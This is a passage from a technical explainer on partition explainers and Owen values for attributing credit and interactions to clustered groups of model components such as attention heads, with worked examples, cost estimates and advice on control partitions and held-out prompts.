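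Researchers can average an interaction over many prompts only if the groups mean the same thing in each one. When a feature appeared in the graphs of two US states, probe prompting put it in the same supernode 76.6% of the time, compared with 47.5% for books. Some changes are appropriate, such as a feature moving from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento", but for books 39.7% of the assignments were inconsistent. ADAG avoids this problem by making one set of clusters for a whole collection of prompts. Cao and colleagues instead group each circuit separately, then cluster features by how often they end up in the same supernode. Either approach gives a fixed partition, so a researcher can ablate the same groups on every prompt.

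## How does a partition explainer use a clustering?

A partition explainer calculates how much each group matters and how much credit each member should get, whereas ablating whole groups shows only the first. It uses the whole tree that hierarchical clustering produces, so nobody has to choose where to cut it. The best-known example is PartitionExplainer, part of SHAP, a Python library for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. People normally use it on input features, such as columns, pixels and words. In principle, it can also be applied to heads, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features, as the Shapley value can.

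### From a clustering to a tree

For a table of data, SHAP calculates a distance between every pair of columns and builds a tree by agglomerative clustering. The default, which the documentation suggests for most cases, is correlation distance (1 minus the correlation), so two columns that always move in opposite directions are as far apart as possible. Each merge becomes a node in the tree, and the last merge is the root, which contains every column.

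The tree can also reflect the outcome being predicted. SHAP's *Exact explainer*, a tutorial on predicting income from census data, clusters columns by how much of their information about income they share. Only marital status and relationship shared more than half of that information. SHAP accepts any tree the user supplies, so a researcher studying a network could build one from downstream similarity.

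The explainer starts at the root and divides the credit at each node between its two branches. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) points out that recursive values of this kind depend only on the shape of the tree, not on the heights of the merges. The explainer therefore treats two columns that merge at a correlation of 0.1 the same way as two that merge at 0.99.

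### The Owen value

For a single partition, the *Owen value* is the same average as the Shapley value, but taken only over orders in which the members of each group are consecutive. With the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, 8 of the 24 possible orders qualify. The order 3, 4, 2, 1 counts, but 1, 3, 2, 4 does not, because 3 separates 1 from 2.

Suppose there are m groups and component i belongs to a group G with g members. Its Owen value is

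Σ over T, Σ over S of [1 / (m·C(m−1, t))] · [1 / (g·C(g−1, s))] · [v(T ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ S)]

T is any set of the other groups, with all their members switched on, and t is the number of groups in it. S is any set of s other members of G, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first weight is the probability that exactly the groups in T come before G in a random order of the groups. The second is the probability that exactly the members in S come before i in a random order of G's members.

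*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with six components in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The Owen value of component 1 uses eight differences, while its Shapley value uses 32. The difference that component 1 makes has a weight of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 when all the other components are off, and 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 when component 6 is the only other one on.

The Owen values of the members of a group G add up to G's Shapley value in the quotient game, where each group acts as a single component. In every allowed order, the members of G switch on one after another, so the intermediate values of v cancel when we add up their contributions. The sum is v with all of G on minus v with all of G off, which is G's contribution in the quotient game. Averaging this over the allowed orders gives G's Shapley value.

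The Owen values of a group's members add up to the group's Shapley value in the quotient game, where each group counts as one player. Ordinary Shapley values lack this property. Suppose a network succeeds only when components a, b and c are all on. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3, so a and b together get 2/3. But if a and b form one group and c another, each group gets 1/2 in the quotient game. The Owen values are 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/2 for c, which match those group totals. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) uses the property to explain predictions about graphs that change over time, so that the credit for an event's details, such as its timing, adds up to the credit for the event itself.

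### Splitting credit down a tree

A tree contains groups within groups, and applying the same idea at every level gives *recursive Owen values*, sometimes called Winter values. Rashid and colleagues write the rule for a tree with two branches at each node. If a node T splits into T₁ and T₂, and i is in T₁, then

Ω(i; Q, T) = ½ Ω(i; Q, T₁) + ½ Ω(i; Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

The context Q is the set of components outside T that are switched on. Component i gets the average of its credit with the other branch off and its credit with the other branch on. The recursion ends when the node is a single component i, which gets v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q).

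Suppose the tree is ((1, 2), (3, 4)), and v is 8 if 1 or 2 is on, plus 4 if 1 and 3 are both on. With everything on, v is 12.

At the root, the group {1, 2} adds 8 when {3, 4} is off and 12 when it is on, so it gets the average, 10. The group {3, 4} adds 0 when {1, 2} is off and 4 when it is on, so it gets 2. The explainer then splits each group twice, once with the other group off and once with it on. This table shows what each component adds in the four resulting situations.

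| Component | Other group off, partner off | Other group off, partner on | Other group on, partner off | Other group on, partner on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages add up to 10 for the first group and 2 for the second. Calculating them requires 12 of the 16 possible subsets. The other four are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, which each contain one member from each group.

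The ordinary Shapley values are also 6, 4, 2 and 0, because every effect in this example involves at most two components. Any tree splits the joint effect of two components equally between them, so the choice of tree can change the credit only when three or more components act jointly, as a, b and c do above. SHAP's documentation mentions a narrower case, that the two kinds of value agree for linear models.

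This may be why the two are often close in practice. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* finds them close for a model that predicts house prices from eight columns, probably because most of the model's effects involve only one or two columns. The demo's own explanation is that the tree method measures each column with all the others masked and with none masked, and that these two results bound the column's credit. But the credit can fall outside these bounds. If component 1 matters only when exactly one of components 2 and 3 is on, it adds nothing in either case, but its Shapley value is 1/3.

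### How many evaluations a tree requires

The cost depends on how deep the tree is. Below the root, every step down the tree adds one more neighboring branch that can be on or off, which doubles the number of contexts. A node j steps below the root therefore has 2ʲ contexts. Splitting it in one context takes two new evaluations, one with each branch on. The total is

2 + the sum of 2ʲ⁺¹ over all nodes that split

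where the first 2 is for v with everything off and v with everything on.

In a balanced tree, level j has 2ʲ nodes with 2ʲ contexts each, so splitting them all takes 2 × 4ʲ evaluations. For n components, adding up the levels gives 2(n² − 1)/3, plus the first 2. Rashid and colleagues reach the same growth rate from the recurrence a(d) = 4a(d − 1) + 2 for a tree of depth d. (Their closed formula has an exponent that is one too low, and gives 0 instead of 2 for a single split.)

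In a chain-shaped tree, every merge adds one component to a growing group. The tree has one node to split at each level from 0 to n − 2, and the explainer evaluates all 2ⁿ possible subsets of the n components.

| Components | Balanced tree | Chain-shaped tree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 44 | 256 |
| 32 | 684 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 1,024 | 699,052 | a number with 309 digits |

At one second per evaluation, 32 components take 11 minutes with a balanced tree and 136 years with a chain. Computing recursive Owen values for all 1,024 heads of a model like Llama-3.1-8B would take about eight days with a balanced tree, slightly longer than ablating every pair of heads.

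A linkage rule that produces chains therefore saves no evaluations. In the earlier example of five points on a line, single linkage adds the points one at a time, so its tree needs all 32 subsets, while the complete-linkage tree needs 20. With hundreds of components, the difference could determine whether the calculation is possible. Yet single linkage is the default in SHAP's clustering function hclust. Even if only part of the tree is a chain, a single component 30 steps below the root requires over two billion evaluations, so it helps to check the depth of the deepest component before starting.

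Nodes with more than two branches also require more computation. SHAP's CoalitionExplainer allows them, but the work at each node grows as 2ᵏ for k branches. If every node had four branches, 1,024 components would need about 15 million evaluations instead of 700,000. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) estimates that the amount of computation typically lies between the square and the cube of the number of components.

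### Running out of evaluations

PartitionExplainer stops after 500 evaluations by default. According to its source code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, it always chooses as the next node to split the one that changes the output most when switched on, with each change weighted by how much its context counts. When the evaluations run out, the code takes the credit left on each node that still contains several components and divides it equally among those components.

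With the four-component example, splitting one node at a time gives these results:

| Evaluations | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

After six evaluations, component 4 still gets a credit of 1, although it does nothing. A reader who saw only the final numbers could not tell this credit from a measured effect.

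For a large model, the default limit of 500 evaluations is far too low. If 1,024 heads are clustered into a balanced tree, fully calculating one head's credit takes 2,046 evaluations beyond the first two. With the default limit, every head's credit would therefore come partly from splitting some group's credit equally among its heads.

Splitting the groups with the largest effects first can also hide effects that cancel out. If one head adds 5 to the score and another subtracts 5, a group containing both has no net effect. The explainer will split that group last, and if it runs out of evaluations before then, it will assign both heads zero. This is another reason to build the tree from a similarity measure that separates components with opposite effects.

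Leaving credit on a group makes sense for text and images, where the group is a phrase or a patch. The SHAP tutorial *Partition explainer* says this can be undesirable for table columns, and the library uses other explainers for tables by default. Heads are more like columns, because an equal share of a group's credit gives no information about what each head does.

Sampling avoids the problem. A coin flip at each node decides which branch comes first, which produces a random order that respects the tree. Switching the components on in that order gives one estimate for every component, and the average over many orders approaches the recursive Owen values. SHAP's permutation explainer can respect a tree in this way. For 1,024 heads, one order takes 1,023 evaluations beyond the first two, so the eight days needed for an exact calculation is enough time for over 680 orders. The number of evaluations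 per order is the same for a chain as for a balanced tree. The estimates contain random error, but the researcher can measure it by comparing orders.

### Reading interactions from the tree

Researchers who want interactions rather than credit can use a faster option in the same code, called fixed context. Normally the explainer splits each node in every context. With fixed context, it splits each node only once, with everything outside the node either off or on. It then records the interaction between the node's two branches, which takes four measurements, all with the outside components in that same state.

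In the four-component example, the interaction between components 1 and 2 is −8, because each can substitute for the other. The interaction is 0 between 3 and 4, and +4 between the two groups. Both contexts give the same results, though the code stores them with the opposite sign when the outside components are on. The +4 shows that something in one group works together with something in the other, but further tests would be needed to find that 1 and 3 are responsible.

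For n components, this takes 2n evaluations and gives n − 1 interactions, whatever the shape of the tree. With 1,024 heads, that is 2,048 evaluations, or 34 minutes at one second each. The results include interactions inside groups, which the quotient game does not show. If the tree puts similar components next to each other, many of these interactions will test for redundancy. But the method measures interactions only between neighboring branches, and in only one context. In a language model, it is usually better to keep the outside components on, because a model with nearly all its heads off may not produce sensible output. The researcher should take the interactions directly from the tree, since the final credits mix them with the separate effects.

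### What it means to account for correlations

SHAP's documentation says that correlations between features in the same group are "accounted for". This is true in a limited sense.

Suppose a loan application gives the same income in dollars and in euros. If an explainer masks only the dollar column by filling in values from other applicants, the two incomes will no longer match. The model was never trained on such an application, so its prediction may be meaningless. If the two columns form a group, their total credit comes only from evaluations in which both are present or both are masked, so it does not depend on how the model handles mismatched incomes.

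The split of that total between the two columns does depend on it, because the explainer has to mask one column without the other to compute the split. The grouping also doesn't help with correlations between groups. If occupation is in a different part of the tree, the explainer will still combine one applicant's occupation with another's income. All of this assumes that the clustering put the correlated columns together.

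The claim is even weaker inside a network, where ablating a whole group still changes the inputs of later heads outside it. Evaluations that break up a group are also sometimes necessary, since tests for redundancy depend on them.

### Heads, neurons and features as the components

There seem to be no published examples of a partition explainer applied to the heads, neurons or sparse-autoencoder features inside a model. Researchers have calculated Shapley values for such components, but without using a clustering tree.

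Most of these methods rely on sampling. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated values for the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and found that removing the 30 highest-scoring filters effectively destroyed its accuracy. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) gives every attention head a gate that is 0 or 1 and samples orders of heads. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar method to whole layers.

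Exact calculations are possible when there are few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides one head's credit among its queries, keys and values (the three sets of vectors it uses to decide where to attend and what to copy), which takes eight evaluations. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) tests all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2 small. A nearly balanced tree over ten heads would need only 76 of these subsets. But the paper scores the redundancy of two heads by its largest value over all contexts, and the tree would omit many of the contexts where that redundancy might appear.

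*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) comes closest to grouping. It calculates Shapley values for groups of activations to save time. The groups are the feature maps of an image model, so they come from the architecture rather than from clustering.

Applying a partition explainer to a network would mainly require a new masking step. For heads, the researcher could apply the averaging ablation from the GPT-2 small experiments to every head outside S, and take the model's average score over a fixed set of prompts as v(S). For sparse-autoencoder features, *MinShap* (2026) sets the features outside S to zero, decodes the rest, and passes the result to the later layers. This leaves out the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so v with every feature on is not the original model's score. Adding the error back in every evaluation would fix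 this.

SHAP could then run almost unchanged. The researcher would give it a row of 1,024 ones as the input, a row of zeros as the background, and a function that ablates every head marked with a zero and returns the score. The researcher would have to build the tree separately by clustering the heads' behavior, because a row of zeros has no correlations to cluster.

The more serious difficulty is that much of the credit would come from evaluating a badly damaged model. On a balanced tree, half the weight in each head's credit comes from evaluations in which at least half of all the heads are off. The two sampling studies of language models avoid such evaluations. The study of heads stops adding to a sample once fewer than half the heads remain, and the study of layers never removes more than four layers. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* acknowledges that this limit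 makes the values too high, but argues that it preserves their order.

A partition explainer can't skip these evaluations without changing what it calculates, so it probably suits the groups in one circuit best, with the rest of the model left on. The 25 clusters that Arora and colleagues list for the Dallas question would need 460 evaluations on a nearly balanced tree, which would take under eight minutes and stay within SHAP's default limit.

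## How can the choice of groups change the measured attributions and interactions?

The network from the earlier example outputs 1 if C and at least one of A and B are on, and 0 otherwise. Both the interaction and the credit each component gets depend on the grouping.

| Groups | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Interaction between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley values) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | – |
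| {A, B} and {C} (Owen values) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| {A, C} and {B} (Owen values) | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

In the last row, A gets credit and B gets none, even though they do the same job, because the Owen value counts only orders in which A and C are next to each other. B therefore comes either before both, when it can't change the output, or after both, when the output is already 1. A gets 1/4 because it sometimes comes right after C and before B, which raises the output to 1.

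Economists know this network as the glove game. In *Applied cooperative game theory*, Wiese (2010) works out the middle row for two people who each own a left glove and a third who owns a right glove. Only a matching pair has any value. The two left-glove owners get 1/3 between them when they bargain separately and 1/2 when they form a cartel, because the right-glove owner can no longer make them compete.

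### Dividends

The *dividend* of a set of components is the part of v that belongs to exactly that set and to none of its subsets. To calculate it, start with the smallest sets and subtract what they already explain:

d(T) = v(T) − the sum of d(S) over all smaller sets S inside T

In the example, each component alone gives 0, so the single dividends are zero. A and C together give 1, so d(AC) = 1. Likewise, d(BC) = 1, while d(AB) = 0. All three together also give 1, but the pair dividends already sum to 2, so d(ABC) = −1. This negative dividend corrects for the redundancy of A and B.

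Dividends depend only on v, not on the partition. The partition affects how a credit rule shares them out. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give both rules in this form:

Shapley value of i = Σ d(T) / |T|

Owen value of i = Σ d(T) / (m(T) · g(i, T))

Both sums run over the sets T that contain i. |T| is the number of components in T, m(T) is the number of groups with members in T, and g(i, T) is the number of T's members in the same group as i. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of T. The Owen value splits it equally among the groups with members in T, then splits each group's share equally among its members in T.

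A pair's dividend is split in half either way. If the two components share a group, then m = 1 and g = 2, and if they don't, then m = 2 and g = 1. So only the dividend of ABC can cause the differences in the first table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of d(AC) and d(BC), for any partition | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Share of d(ABC), no groups | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Share of d(ABC), groups {A, B} and {C} | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
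| Share of d(ABC), groups {A, C} and {B} | −1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 |

Adding the first row to any of the others gives the credits above. With {A, C} and {B}, B alone receives half of the correction for redundancy, which cancels all the credit it gets with C.

As with trees, only interactions of three or more components can make Owen and Shapley values differ, and only when those components are spread unevenly over the groups. If three interacting components are in three different groups, each gets a third of the credit for the interaction under both rules. Segal (2003) showed that merging two players raises their joint credit if the other players make them less complementary and lowers it if the others make them more complementary. In the example, the interaction between A and B is 0 when C is off and −1 when C is on, so grouping them raises their joint credit from 1/3 to 1/2. If the network needed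 all three components, C would raise that interaction from 0 to 1, and grouping A and B would lower their joint credit from 2/3 to 1/2.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) turns this into a diagnostic by subtracting the Shapley values of a group's members from the group's Shapley value in the quotient game. The effects of single components and pairs cancel, so any remainder comes from sets of three or more components that span more than one group. For {A, B}, the remainder is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A remainder of zero does not rule out such effects, because they can cancel one another or be spread evenly over the groups. The diagnostic also needs the individual Shapley values, which most people group components to avoid calculating.

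### The interaction between two groups

For groups G and H, with everything else off, the interaction is v(G ∪ H) − v(G) − v(H) + v(∅). The first term is the sum of the dividends of all sets inside the two groups combined. Subtracting v(G) and v(H) removes the sets that lie entirely within one group, and adding v(∅) corrects for removing the empty set twice. This leaves

interaction of G and H = Σ d(T), over all sets T within G ∪ H that touch both G and H

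(The version that He and colleagues print omits the condition that T lies within the groups in question. Without it, {A, B} would have a dividend of 1 by itself, although it does nothing without C.)

When the groups are {A, B} and {C}, the sets that touch both are AC, BC and ABC, and their dividends add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When the groups are {A, C} and {B}, the sets that touch both are AB, BC and ABC, and their dividends add up to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The second total is zero because the cooperation between B and C cancels the redundancy between A and B.

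If other groups stay on during the measurement, the sum also includes sets that contain their members. With every component as its own group, the interaction between A and B is d(AB) = 0 when C is off and d(AB) + d(ABC) = −1 when C is on. Aghilar and colleagues explain that some published interaction scores use only the pair's own dividend, while others also include the dividends of larger sets. The Shapley interaction index, which averages over contexts, gives −1/2 for A and B. Two studies can therefore report different interactions for the same groups just because one kept the rest of the model on.

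### Interactions inside a group disappear

If A and B form a group, a network that needs A, B and C all at once has the same quotient game as the example. In both networks, the group and C each give 0 alone and 1 together, so their interaction is 1. The Owen values are also the same, at 1/4 each for A and B and 1/2 for C, although calculating them involves switching A and B on separately. The results match even though A and B are substitutes in the example, while in the second network each is useless without the other.

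Two more runs would distinguish the two networks, one with only A switched off and one with only B switched off, keeping C on in both. In each run, the output stays at 1 in the first network and falls to 0 in the second. The interaction between A and B is therefore −1 in the first network and +1 in the second.

Ablating every pair of heads within each group is practical in a model with 1,024 heads. Thirty groups of about 34 heads contain roughly 17,000 internal pairs, which take 4.7 hours at one second per ablation, compared with six days for all pairs of heads. Testing the internal pairs seems well worth doing whenever the groups come from a similarity measure, since similar components are the most likely to be redundant.

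### Opposite effects cancel

Suppose the score rises by 3 when A and C are both on and falls by 3 when B and D are both on. The interaction between the groups {A, B} and {C, D} is then 3 − 3 = 0, the same as if no component in one group interacted with any component in the other.

Splitting one of the groups works better than trying other partitions, which may not help. The interaction between {A} and {C, D} is +3 and the one between {B} and {C, D} is −3, and measuring both takes four extra runs. In contrast, all three ways of dividing the four components into two pairs give zero. With {A, D} and {B, C}, both effects still cross between the groups and cancel, and with {A, C} and {B, D}, both are inside groups. A researcher who wants to claim that two important groups are independent should split at least one of them.

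Attributions of opposite sign also cancel when components are grouped, and how much they cancel depends on when the components are active. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, studied models that add up a separate contribution from each input column. They define a group's importance by summing its members' contributions on each example, taking the absolute value and averaging over examples. A group of two columns with opposite effects was slightly more important than either column when the columns were independent, but less important than either when they were strongly correlated. Age and medication could behave like this in medical data, since age raises a patient's risk, medication lowers it, and older patients take more medication.

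The same thing can happen with two heads. If one adds 3 to the score on half of all prompts and the other subtracts 3 on half of all prompts, each has an importance of 1.5.

| When the two heads are active | Importance of the pair |
|---|---|
| On the same prompts | 0 |
| Independently | 1.5 |
| Never on the same prompt | 3 |

Clustering by co-activation groups heads that are active on the same prompts, where opposite effects cancel most. Taking the absolute value of the effect on each prompt before averaging preserves the effects in the last two rows. Averaging the signed effects over prompts first gives the pair a score of zero in all three rows.

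### Redundant components, together or apart

Now let the output be 1 if A or B is on, and let D and E have no effect. With the groups {A, B} and {D, E}, ablating the first group reduces the output from 1 to 0, so it is clearly important. With {A, D} and {B, E}, ablating either group alone changes nothing, so both look dispensable. Ablating both reduces the output to 0, which gives an interaction of −1.

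When redundant components are in the same group, ablating that group shows that they matter but not that they can replace each other. Detecting the redundancy requires putting them in separate groups and ablating those groups jointly.

A simulation in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* shows that the method of removing a group also affects its measured importance. The data had three groups of ten columns. The second group was almost a copy of the first, the third was separate, and the target depended twice as strongly on the first group's signal as on the third's. Leaving out either of the first two groups and retraining the model changed its error by about 0.01 or less, while leaving out the third raised it by 1.01. Scrambling a group's values without retraining reversed the ranking, because the trained model was using both of the first two groups. The error rose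 by 2.64 and 2.57 for those groups and by 1.75 for the third.

Ablating heads is more like scrambling, because the network isn't retrained afterward. But the backup heads in GPT-2 small take over immediately, so redundant heads can look just as dispensable as the columns did after retraining. Whether splitting up redundant components hides their importance depends on whether the network uses them all at once or uses some only when others are removed.

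### Larger groups collect more credit

If eight components each add 1 to the score, a group of six gets a credit of 6 and a group of two gets a credit of 2. Ranking groups by credit then partly ranks them by size. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) proposes dividing a group's importance by an increasing function of its size, so that a small group ranks above a large one with the same total importance.

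Dividing a group's importance by its size can also mislead. In another simulation from *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, a group of six columns contained two useful ones and a group of two contained one, and all three useful columns had the same effect. The large group was about twice as important. If each useful column counts as 1, dividing by size gives the small group 1/2 and the large group 2/6, so the small group looks better even though the large one holds more information. Whether to divide depends on whether the question is about the whole group or its typical member.

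A group's credit doesn't always grow with its size. If a task needs all eight components and they are split into groups of six and two, the quotient game gives each group half of the credit. Dividing a group's credit equally among its members would then give each component in the smaller group three times as much as each one in the larger group, even though all eight are equally necessary.

Group size can affect the measured interaction because the number of pairs that cross between two groups is the product of their sizes. Two groups of ten have 100 such pairs, and two groups of two have 4. If every pair has a dividend of 0.01, the interactions are 1 and 0.04. If the dividends are 0.01 in size but random in sign, the typical interactions are about 0.1 and 0.02. Dividing by the number of pairs is correct in the first case, but in the second it makes the typical interaction between the large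 groups five times smaller than that between the small groups. Comparing with random groups of the same sizes works in both cases.

How tightly a group's members correlate can also matter. The 2021 simulations included three groups of ten columns that affected the target in the same way but differed in their internal correlation. On average, the loosest group measured less than half as important as the tightest when the model was a random forest and the measures relied on scrambling. This probably happened because the forest had learned to rely more on the correlated columns, so it may not carry over to heads in a trained transformer. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the tightest clusters are the most important.

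When a group's credit is assigned to its individual members, it has to be divided among them. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) cut time series into segments and calculated one Shapley value per segment. If each point in a 50-point segment received the segment's full credit of 0.5, the total would be 25. Dividing the credit by the segment's length gives each point 0.01, and this division improved their evaluation scores in the vast majority of cases.

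### Groups from one corpus, measurements on another

A network may use different components for the same task when the wording changes. Suppose it needs A and C for prompts in one template and B and C for prompts in another. A researcher who clusters components on the first template will get the groups {A, C} and {B}, because A and C are active together and B is inactive.

| Prompts used for the measurement | Interaction between {A, C} and {B} |
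|---|---|
| First template | 0 |
| Second template | 1 |
| Half of each | 1/2 |

On the second template, A contributes nothing to the interaction of 1 and is in the group only because of what it did on other prompts. On the mixed prompts, A, B and C get credits of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These are the same credits as in the two networks compared earlier, although A and B were substitutes in one of those networks and both essential in the other, while here A and B each have their own type of prompt.

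Real models do use different components for different prompts, even within one task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement. They found a circuit for each prompt, using a circuit size that reproduced the model's behavior to within 20% on average. The prompt templates fell into two sets. Circuits shared many connections within a set but almost none between sets. Circuits also differed between templates in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, and they found no strong evidence that training models to be sparser removes these differences. They studied which connections matter rather than how components cluster, but if the two sets of templates rely on different components, a single clustering is unlikely to be right for both.

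Changing the sample without changing the wording causes smaller differences. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an average Jaccard score of 0.561 between circuits found on prompts redrawn at random from the same dataset, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same instability when researchers swap examples for others with an equivalent meaning. Some of this instability comes from the method used to find circuits, since Wu and colleagues' improved version was at least as stable as the standard one, and often more stable.

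The obvious remedy is to cluster and measure on the same kind of prompts and report interactions for each template separately. Each estimate then uses fewer prompts, so with ten templates its standard error is about 3.2 times that of the pooled estimate. Wu and colleagues point out that the number of possible templates has no limit, so even per-template results support claims only about wordings similar to those tested.

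### Choosing and testing groups on the same prompts

It is sensible to use the same kind of prompts for clustering and for measuring interactions, but not the very same prompts. Suppose that 30 groups don't interact at all and that each measured interaction has a standard error of 0.1 because the prompts are a limited sample. There are 435 pairs of groups, and if their errors are independent, the largest measured interaction will be about 0.3. If the researcher tries 20 partitions and keeps the one with the largest measured interaction, that interaction will be nearly 0.4. On new prompts, the measured interaction between the same two groups would average zero.

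Neuroscientists have made this mistake with brain scans. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how analyses that were not independent of the selection step produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behavior. The paper is named after a study that scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and found "significant" brain activity, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

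Nobody seems to have measured this bias for clusters of heads or features. It should be smallest when the clustering uses only activations, which don't include the model's score. It should be larger when the clustering uses downstream measures such as the loss Hessian, which estimates the interactions themselves, and even larger when the researcher chooses the number of groups after looking at the interactions.

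Measuring the interactions on held-out prompts removes the bias. The researcher uses half of the prompts to choose the groups, their number and the pairs of interest, then measures the interactions on the other half. This needs no additional prompts, but the standard error is 1.4 times what it would be with all of them. If the conclusion is meant to cover new wordings, entire templates should go into the held-out half. Otherwise both halves contain the same templates, and the test can't detect a grouping that works only for those templates.

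### Control partitions

Testing on held-out prompts shows whether an interaction is real, but not whether it depends on the grouping, since large random groups can also interact strongly. To check this, a researcher can shuffle the components between groups within each layer, as Shilov and colleagues did for their ablation tests.

Measuring all the pairwise interactions among 30 groups takes 466 runs: 435 with two groups off, 30 with one group off, and one with everything on. At one second each, that is about eight minutes. Repeating this for nineteen random partitions would add about two and a half hours. If the real partition were no different from a random one, the probability that its largest interaction would exceed the largest in all nineteen random ones would be 1 in 20. Comparing the largest values also corrects for having tested 435 pairs.

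For credit, theory gives the average of this control in advance. López and Saboya (2009), in *On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values*, prove that averaging the Owen values over all partitions with the same group sizes gives the Shapley value. *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009) extends this to any random choice of partition that treats all components alike. In the example, there are three ways to form one pair and one single component:

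| Groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {A, C} and {B} | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| {B, C} and {A} | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

A component's Owen value therefore differs from its Shapley value by exactly the credit that this particular grouping adds or takes away. The result is also a reason not to average Owen values over many random partitions to make them more robust, because the average approaches the Shapley value, which ignores groups.

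It is more useful to compare a few plausible partitions and report the range of results. These partitions could use different similarity measures, samples of prompts or numbers of groups. The number of groups deserves particular attention because Papadeas and colleagues, who compared eight ways of segmenting time series, found that the number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the segmentation method did. Segments of equal length did better than most of the sophisticated alternatives. However, any segment consists of neighboring points, which usually have something in common, and arbitrary groups of heads don't have that advantage.

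Each additional partition needs its own runs, since two partitions rarely have groups in common. When credits are estimated by sampling, *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) shows that the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Dividing a fixed number of samples evenly among five partitions therefore makes each estimate's error about 2.2 times as large. The paper also describes how to save runs by drawing a new random set of components and a new background example together for each sample. In a network, this would mean testing each random set on one random prompt rather than on the whole collection.

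*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a comparison with a network with random weights, like the one Lange and colleagues made for their clusters. This takes as long as the original analysis and is a weak test of interactions, because a random network can't do the task and its score will stay near chance whichever groups are ablated. Shuffling the groups in the trained network is a stricter test, and a researcher who can run only one control would do better to use shuffled groups, measured on held-out prompts.

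## What do theorems and experiments show about good and bad groupings?

The strongest theoretical case for grouping by dependence comes from Miroshnikov and colleagues, who studied predictive models with correlated input columns. They prove that if the groups are statistically independent of one another, each group's credit does not depend on how the explainer fills in missing inputs. Models that make similar predictions also get similar group credits, even if they use the columns inside a group differently.

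### Two ways to fill in missing inputs

A predictive model needs a value for every column, so calculating v(S) means filling in the columns outside S. The *marginal game* fills them in with values from other people in the data, whatever the columns in S contain. The *conditional game* uses only values that tend to occur together with the known ones:

marginal v(S) = E[f(x, X′)]

conditional v(S) = E[f(x, X′) given that the columns in S equal x]

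Here f is the model, x holds the known values, X′ holds a randomly drawn person's values for the missing columns, and E is the average.

The loan application gives the same income in dollars and in euros. If both columns are rescaled to average zero and an applicant has the value z in each, then a model that adds the two columns and a model that doubles the dollar column and ignores the euro column both predict 2z.

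| Model | Game | Credit to dollars | Credit to euros | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars + euros | marginal | z | z | 0 |
| 2 × dollars | marginal | 2z | 0 | 0 |
| Either model | conditional | z | z | −2z |

The marginal credits differ between the models because they describe what each model does with its inputs, while the conditional credits are the same because they depend only on predictions for realistic applicants. But the conditional game gives an interaction of −2z, although both models are plain sums. That interaction comes from the data, where either column can replace the other.

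Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that, with conditional Shapley values, two models' credits for a column never differ by more than the models' predictions do, where both differences are root-mean-square over the data. With marginal Shapley values, two models with nearly the same predictions can have credits that are arbitrarily far apart if the columns are dependent enough.

In the conditional game, if n columns are near copies of one another and the model uses only them, each gets about 1/n of the credit, so all of them can look unimportant. Estimating the conditional averages is also infeasible with many columns, because few people in the data will match the known values.

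### Three ways to credit a group

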